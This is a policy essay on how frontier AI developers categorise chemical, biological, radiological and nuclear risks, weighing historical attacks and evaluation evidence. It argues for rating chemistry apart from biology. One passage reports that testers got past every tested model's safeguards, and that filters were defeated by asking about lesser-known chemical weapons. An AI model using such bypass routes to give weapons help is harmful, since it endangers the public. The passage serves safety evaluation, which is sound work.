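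Another possibility is that the companies have done very little. SB 53 requires a developer to summarise the assessments done under its own framework, and OpenAI's framework commits the company to research on nuclear and radiological threats but not to regular tests. If OpenAI doesn't test its models for nuclear risks, it has no results to summarise. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found a similar weakness more generally. The leading companies had published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached, but these sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits and clear rules about who makes decisions.

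Regulators could still ask for more. The AI Office could decide that tiers for CBRN must work for all four weapon types, or ask signatories to use the proxy tests that the Code already suggests. California was still working out how to implement SB 53 in November 2026, according to *Trust but Verify* (2026), by Singer, Bateman and colleagues. Both state laws let a company remove details for national security reasons, but it must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those reasons permit. Readers could therefore learn that someone had tested the model even if the section on nuclear weapons was heavily redacted.

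## Does chemistry belong with biology?

OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic had to decide whether chemical weapons belong with biological ones, but none of them has argued directly that one category suits both. Lawmakers in Europe and the United States did not face this decision because they kept all four types of CBRN risk.

The companies made some arguments in passing for pairing chemistry with biology, and specialists in weapons and treaties make others. A few are reconstructions, inferred from what a company said about another subject. The table labels each argument by source and includes the main arguments against the pairing.

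| Argument | Side | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| The materials are easier to get than fissile material | For | Developers (OpenAI in 2023, Anthropic in 2026) |
| Knowledge and laboratory skill are the obstacle in both fields | For | Partly developers (Anthropic on knowledge, Meta on shared expertise) |
| Companies can test both without classified information | For | Reconstructed from OpenAI's reasons for moving nuclear risk |
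| The same safeguards serve both | For | Reconstructed from Anthropic's general criteria for choosing threats |
| Toxins fall under both the chemical and the biological weapons treaties | For | Outside specialists |
| Chemicals do not spread from person to person, so each attack does less harm | Against | Developers (Anthropic directly, OpenAI through its remark on severity) |
| Bulk production and dispersal matter more than knowledge | Against | Outside specialists, including Enemark |

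### Materials and know-how

The best evidence for comparing how hard chemical and biological weapons are to make comes from Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese doomsday cult that tried to make both in the 1990s. The same leaders funded both programmes for the same purpose, so the comparison is unusually fair. *Aum Shinrikyo* (Yuki, Hough and colleagues, 2011) draws on interviews and correspondence with the cult's former leaders.

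The cult succeeded with chemical weapons but failed with biological ones. It bought the equipment and materials for its nerve agent on the open market, according to *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011), Global Security Newswire's report on the study's launch. Its biologists struggled with contaminated cultures, and their leader was a virologist trying to work with bacteria. Richard Danzig, the former US Navy secretary who led the study, said that growing bacteria takes "a hands-on feel", whereas a trained person can make a chemical agent by following a recipe.

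This supports the argument about materials, at least for chemistry. It weakens the argument that the same obstacle holds attackers back in both fields, because Aum's biologists lacked practical skill while its chemists mostly had the skill they needed. The cult was also not a group of novices, since its founder had recruited scientists from Japan's top universities. He paid for their work with followers' donations and the profits of yoga classes and health food businesses.

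The implications for AI are unclear. Chemistry may deserve less attention than biology, because if trained chemists can already make a weapon, a model adds little to what they can do. But chemistry could also become dangerous sooner, because a model might partly replace training for people who don't have it, and there might be less training to replace in chemistry than in biology.

A trial with novices could help settle this, but the published trials are about biology. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes a pilot the company ran in 2024, in which some participants did basic biology procedures with help from Claude and others had only the internet. The company found no uplift. Everyone did surprisingly well, which suggested that tacit knowledge might be a weaker barrier than many people think. But the pilot had only eight participants,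 so it can't establish much.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, gives stronger evidence. In one of the institute's studies, people without a scientific background wrote laboratory protocols for a virology task. Those who used leading models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol compared with those who used only the internet. A matching study in chemistry would show whether a model can stand in for Danzig's trained person.

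Anthropic's reasons for concentrating on biology also weaken the materials argument for pairing it with chemistry. Anthropic points out that synthetic DNA is getting cheaper, suppliers sell standardised kits, and common laboratory equipment is easy to buy. These are changes in biotechnology, and the company describes no similar trend in chemistry. Biological and chemical materials are both easier to get than plutonium, but access may be getting easier only in biology.

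### What past attacks did

OpenAI and Anthropic both prioritize biological risk because a biological attack could do more harm than a chemical one. Four past events give some idea of the scale.

In March 1988, the Iraqi government attacked the Kurdish town of Halabja with poison gas. Human Rights Watch's *Genocide in Iraq* (1993) puts the civilian death toll at up to 5,000 and records forty chemical attacks on Kurdish targets in 1987 and 1988. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW, 2019) calls Halabja the most lethal use of chemical weapons against civilians in history.

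Aum Shinrikyo released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway in March 1995. Thirteen people died at the time and another in 2020, according to ABC News' *30 years after deadly Tokyo subway gassing* (2025). The FBI describes a series of letters containing anthrax, sent in 2001, as the worst biological attack in US history.

The radiological case is a 1987 accident in the Brazilian city of Goiânia, where caesium chloride from an abandoned source spread for more than two weeks before anyone noticed. *Goiania's Legacy*, from the International Radiation Protection Association, describes it as the worst accident with a radioactive source that the world had seen. The IAEA, the UN's nuclear agency, reports that medical teams screened more than 112,000 people in a stadium over the next two months.

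| Event | Type | Deaths | Others affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halabja, 1988 | Chemical, by a state | Up to 5,000 | Many survivors with lasting suffering |
| Tokyo subway, 1995 | Chemical, by a cult | 14 | More than 6,000 sickened |
| Anthrax letters, 2001 | Biological | 5 | 17 sickened |
| Goiânia, 1987 | Radiological accident | 4 | About 250 contaminated |

Ranked by these deaths, chemistry would come ahead of biology. But the deaths tell us almost nothing about the biological attack that most worries AI developers, one that spreads from person to person, because anthrax does not spread that way. There is also little experience with non-state groups. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* identifies the anthrax letters and Aum's programme as the only two known non-state attempts to make biological weapons and spread them through the air. The case for putting biology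 first has to rest on how infection works and on natural epidemics, such as the pandemic that Anthropic uses as its benchmark for CB-2.

If each infected person infects two others, a single case leads to 1,024 new cases in the tenth round of infection, without the attacker producing any more of the pathogen. A chemical, by contrast, has to reach every victim directly. The Tokyo sarin attack killed 14 people, and it would take more than 140 attacks with that toll to kill 2,000. Anthropic makes the same distinction when it writes that a virus could spread far beyond its target, unlike "weapons with more local effects".

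The chemical cases also suggest that delivery matters at least as much as chemistry. The Strategist's *Aum Shinrikyo's legacy of toxic terror* attributes the limited toll in Tokyo to crude dispersal. By contrast, Crowley and Dando's *Lost in the Gap* (2023) describes how Russian security forces used an aerosolised drug against hostage-takers in a Moscow theatre in 2002, and more than 120 of the roughly 900 hostages died. States carried out the two deadlier attacks, Moscow and Halabja, using resources that a chatbot can't supply.

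Still, it would be unsafe to assume that a small group could do no more harm than the Tokyo attack did. If poor delivery kept the death toll down, better advice on delivery might make a future attack deadlier, so delivery is partly a problem of knowledge too. The argument about bulk and dispersal is therefore a reason to expect less uplift in chemistry, but not zero uplift.

### Shared tests and shared safeguards

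Legal restrictions and classification also limit research on biological and chemical weapons, although OpenAI's argument about classified nuclear work implies that companies can study them openly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of research on general-purpose AI, describes how studying AI's ability to help with weapons might accidentally break national security laws or the treaties on biological and chemical weapons. Some of the relevant data is also classified, especially data on how states use AI.

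Researchers get around these limits with harmless tasks that resemble the dangerous ones, such as making a medicine or growing low-risk bacteria. Chemistry and biology face much the same limits and allow the same workaround, which is one of the better reasons for treating them alike. Nuclear weapons differ only in degree, since OpenAI had unclassified nuclear questions for o1. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that evaluators have given chemical risks less attention than biological ones. The shortage of chemical tests is harder to excuse because harmless substitutes are available in chemistry too.

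The argument about safeguards holds for only some protections. Banning a user's account, checking a customer's identity and protecting a model's weights from theft should work whatever weapon an attacker has in mind. But developers have to tailor output filters to particular content.

A company can't assume that a good biological filter will also catch chemical requests. The UK AI Security Institute found ways around the safeguards of every system it tested, but biological safeguards had improved the most. In two models released six months apart, an expert needed ten minutes to find a method that worked on biological requests in one, and more than seven hours in the other. The institute's testers often found it much easier to get past safeguards on other subjects, and they explain that some monitoring systems cover only one kind of misuse. They don't give a separate result for chemical weapons,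 but other researchers have defeated filters by asking about lesser-known chemical weapons, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

Outside the companies, defences against biological and chemical weapons have even less in common. Governments and suppliers can screen orders for synthetic DNA, watch for unusual outbreaks and develop antiviral drugs, but these measures would do little against a nerve agent. After the Tokyo attack, Japan banned the production and possession of sarin and trained specialist police units.

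### Toxins and the two treaties

Toxins, the poisons made by living things, are the best reason not to draw a sharp line between chemistry and biology. In an OPCW presentation for diplomats, Vignati and Romero Cantú explain that toxins are not infectious and cannot copy themselves, but can be at least as poisonous as nerve agents. The toxins ricin and saxitoxin are on the Chemical Weapons Convention's lists of controlled chemicals, and the Biological Weapons Convention also covers toxins.

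Crowley and Dando argue that covering toxins under both the biological and chemical weapons treaties has weakened protection against them. They quote the late weapons scholar Julian Perry Robinson, who feared that the overlap could become "a gulf into which things disappear". He thought that the people responsible for each treaty had left toxins to the other treaty.

Syria is Crowley and Dando's most detailed example. When the country declared its chemical weapons in 2013, it gave too little information about its work on toxins. The following year it declared a ricin factory, but said that the ricin had been for medical purposes and that it had disposed of all of it before the treaty applied. International inspectors later confirmed that the factory had been destroyed, but they never verified the stock. Crowley and Dando also point out that chemists can increasingly make and modify substances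 that once came only from organisms, so the line between chemistry and biology is getting harder to draw.

A company that split its category in two could repeat this mistake, with each team expecting the other to deal with toxins. A joint category has the advantage of preventing this, but only if someone tests for toxins. A company could also keep two categories and count toxins in both.

The overlap between chemical and biological weapons is also narrower than the treaties suggest. Toxins resemble biological weapons in their origin, but like chemical weapons, they harm only the people they reach. They show that the two fields share production methods, but not that chemical weapons in general are as dangerous as contagious ones.

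### Chemical weapons and OpenAI's criteria

OpenAI has never published an assessment of chemical weapons alone against its five criteria for tracking a capability, but evidence from past attacks allows a rough one.

Plausibility is the easiest criterion for chemical weapons to meet. A small group that wants to repeat the Tokyo attack but has no competent chemist could use a model in place of one. An expert could also use a model to look for a new chemical weapon, and the 2022 experiment with a drug-discovery model is a precedent for this. Chemical weapons meet the criterion if either path could end in severe harm.

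Chemical risks partly meet OpenAI's measurability criterion. The UK AI Security Institute has a set of more than 280 open-ended chemistry questions, and contractors have written weapons scenarios for OpenAI that included chemistry. But OpenAI asks for tests that closely track the potential for severe harm. Questions about laboratory work reveal little about whether someone could produce a large quantity of a chemical weapon and deliver it, and those steps largely determine how many people die.

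Chemical incidents have varied in severity. Halabja met the threshold of thousands of people killed or gravely injured. Tokyo would meet it only if thousands of the people it sickened were gravely injured, and The Strategist reports that serious injuries were limited. Tokyo's 14 deaths are also well below the 50-death level in OpenAI's framework for regulators, while the death toll in Moscow was more than twice that level.

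If a model helped a group of trained scientists similar to Aum to repeat the Tokyo attack, the risk would not be net new, because Aum carried out that attack 26 years before OpenAI's 2021 baseline. The risk would be net new if the model enabled people with little training to carry out such an attack, or enabled a small group to cause harm on the scale of Halabja.

Chemical weapons meet the requirement that harm be instantaneous or irremediable more clearly than many biological weapons do. Passengers in the Tokyo subway sarin attack were gasping for air within minutes, whereas the incubation period of a biological agent can give doctors time to act.

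Chemical weapons are hard to qualify on their own because the risk must be both severe and new. A government carried out the attack that was clearly severe, and it did not need AI. A small group also managed an attack without AI, but that attack was not clearly severe. To qualify alone, chemical weapons need a scenario in which AI helps a small or poorly trained group kill or gravely injure thousands of people. Such a scenario is conceivable, perhaps through a series of attacks or much better delivery, but no developer has publicly described one, even in general terms.

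### Radiological weapons and the same criteria

The case that a model could help someone make a radiological weapon is weaker, because a model can't supply the radioactive material. In the Goiânia accident, contamination spread for two weeks without anyone intending it, and no expertise was necessary once the material was loose.

Goiânia also complicates the argument that radioactive material is out of reach, since the source ended up in a scrap yard. An official quoted by IRPA says that the rules on radiation in medicine and industry were weak before 1987 and that the accident prompted governments to take the problem more seriously, so sources are presumably harder to get now. Even so, comparing materials with plutonium doesn't distinguish chemical weapons from radiological ones, because a dirty bomb doesn't need plutonium either.

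OpenAI and Google have both tested models in this field, so measurement is no harder here than in chemistry. In both, questions can measure what a model knows but not whether an attacker would get the material.

Radiological weapons look less severe than chemical ones when measured by deaths. Four people died in the Goiânia accident, although a deliberate attack in a crowded place could be worse. Economic damage counts too, but closing and cleaning part of a major city probably wouldn't cost hundreds of billions of dollars.

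The case is weakest on novelty. People who already have the material could probably use it with the tools available in 2021, and a model doesn't remove the main obstacle for people who don't have it. A model might still help someone choose a target or avoid mistakes, which would increase the harm somewhat without creating a new kind of attacker.

Radiological weapons get a mixed result on the last criterion. Panic and closures would begin at once, but radiation can take time to cause illness, and decontamination is partly effective. Medical teams at Goiânia decontaminated hundreds of people.

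| Criterion | Chemical weapons | Radiological weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | Yes | Weakly |
| Measurable | Partly | Partly |
| Severe | Only in an attack much worse than Tokyo | Doubtful on deaths, possible on economic damage |
| Net new | Yes, if a model replaces training | Probably not |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | Yes | Partly |

Chemical weapons do better on plausibility and novelty because training was part of what Aum needed for its chemical weapons, and a model can provide some of that. This gives OpenAI a reasonable basis for treating the two types differently, and a better one than the argument it used about classified nuclear work. But chemical weapons still don't clearly meet the criteria, because they rank only somewhat above radiological weapons on severity, which is also where OpenAI itself ranks them below biological weapons.

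### Whether biology tests can stand in for chemistry

OpenAI relies on biological tests for the whole category, which is safe only if models don't become dangerous in chemistry first. The UK AI Security Institute has published the most useful evidence on this, because it gave models separate sets of open-ended questions in biology and chemistry and compared their scores with those of human experts.

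The biology experts answered 38% of their questions correctly and the chemistry experts 48% of theirs. In 2022, the best models scored about 40% lower than the biologists, but by 2025 they scored about 60% higher. The institute described chemistry as "quickly catching up". On this measure, models advanced in biology before chemistry, and OpenAI's arrangement depends on that order.

The lead may be smaller than it looks. A model that scored 60% above the biologists answered about 61% of the questions correctly. The same score in chemistry would be only about 27% above the chemists, who scored higher than the biologists. The two sets of questions may also have differed in difficulty. On questions about fixing failed experiments, the biologists scored higher than the chemists, 44% to 38%. By late 2025, every leading model the institute tested could beat human experts at this kind of troubleshooting.

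Other results under the institute's joint heading are mostly about biology. The institute mentions chemistry protocols as an example of what it tests, but the three protocol tasks whose results it describes were biological, and the trial with non-experts was too. A reader who saw only the summary, with its single entry for "Chemistry & biology", could easily think the evidence was equally good for both.

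The institute's trends also follow the best score any model has achieved so far. Two such trends can rise together simply because AI is improving at most things, so they don't show that a particular model that is strong in chemistry will also be strong in biology, and OpenAI has to judge particular models. To check the proxy properly, a tester would give many models both sets of questions and look for those that did much better in chemistry than their biology scores predicted.

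Some developers remove data about pathogens from a model's training material, a safeguard that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists among those now in use. If it worked, the model would do worse on biological tests but know as much chemistry as before. A low biological score would then be a poor sign of chemical safety, and it would become more misleading as the safeguard improved.

OpenAI's leading models have been rated High since 2025 on the basis of the proxy, so the company already owes the public chemical safeguards, whatever a chemistry test might find. The missing chemistry tests matter more for deciding how strong those safeguards should be, for assessing models that OpenAI rates below High, and for judging whether a model has reached the Critical level.

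### Other ways to draw the category

A category for biology alone would most accurately describe what OpenAI tests. G42 and Magic chose this option, and the firms in the Frontier Model Forum have found biology the easiest subject to agree on. It would also fit the argument from severity, which OpenAI and Anthropic emphasise most. However, it would remove the promise of chemical safeguards, even though chemistry is the field in which a non-state group has both made a weapon and killed people with it on a city's trains. Developers would also need to specify which category covers toxins.

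If risks are grouped by their worst possible outcome, biology fits best with nuclear weapons. Specialists who met in California in April 2026 paired the two. Herzog and colleagues describe the result as a continuing effort, the Asilomar Process, to develop safeguards against nuclear and biological risks from AI. They accept that AI will affect the two threats differently, but think both raise the same problem of institutions moving more slowly than the companies. This shared problem is a good reason for diplomats and security experts to discuss the threats together, but a much weaker reason for a company to give them one test or one threshold.

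Keeping all four weapon types in one category matches the law and leaves none of them unassigned. It also helps with radiological risk, which otherwise tends to be handled the same way as nuclear risk. But under a single threshold, the most advanced of the four determines the rating, and the companies that used CBRN thresholds in 2025 still gave most of their attention to biology. The broad category works better when a company reports on each type separately, as Google did for Gemini 3 Pro.

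Separate biological and chemical categories seem to fit the evidence best. The weapons differ in how they cause harm and in what stops people from making them, and success in one subject is uncertain evidence of success in the other. A company could rate the two separately and still use the same account checks and security for both, count toxins under both headings, and add chemical filters where the biological ones don't cover a risk.

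The main objection is that chemical weapons might not qualify for a category of their own under OpenAI's criteria. OpenAI could respond by making chemistry a Research Category. That would be consistent, but OpenAI would no longer have to publish results with each major release. It would be better to add a lower level like Google's, which covers "significant but not severe harm." OpenAI could then track a model that made an attack like the Tokyo sarin attack more likely, without having to argue that such an attack would kill thousands.

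Cost is a weaker objection to reporting chemistry separately, because the UK AI Security Institute already tests OpenAI's models and has a set of chemistry questions with an expert score for comparison. The institute and OpenAI could publish a chemistry result for each major release without revealing the questions.
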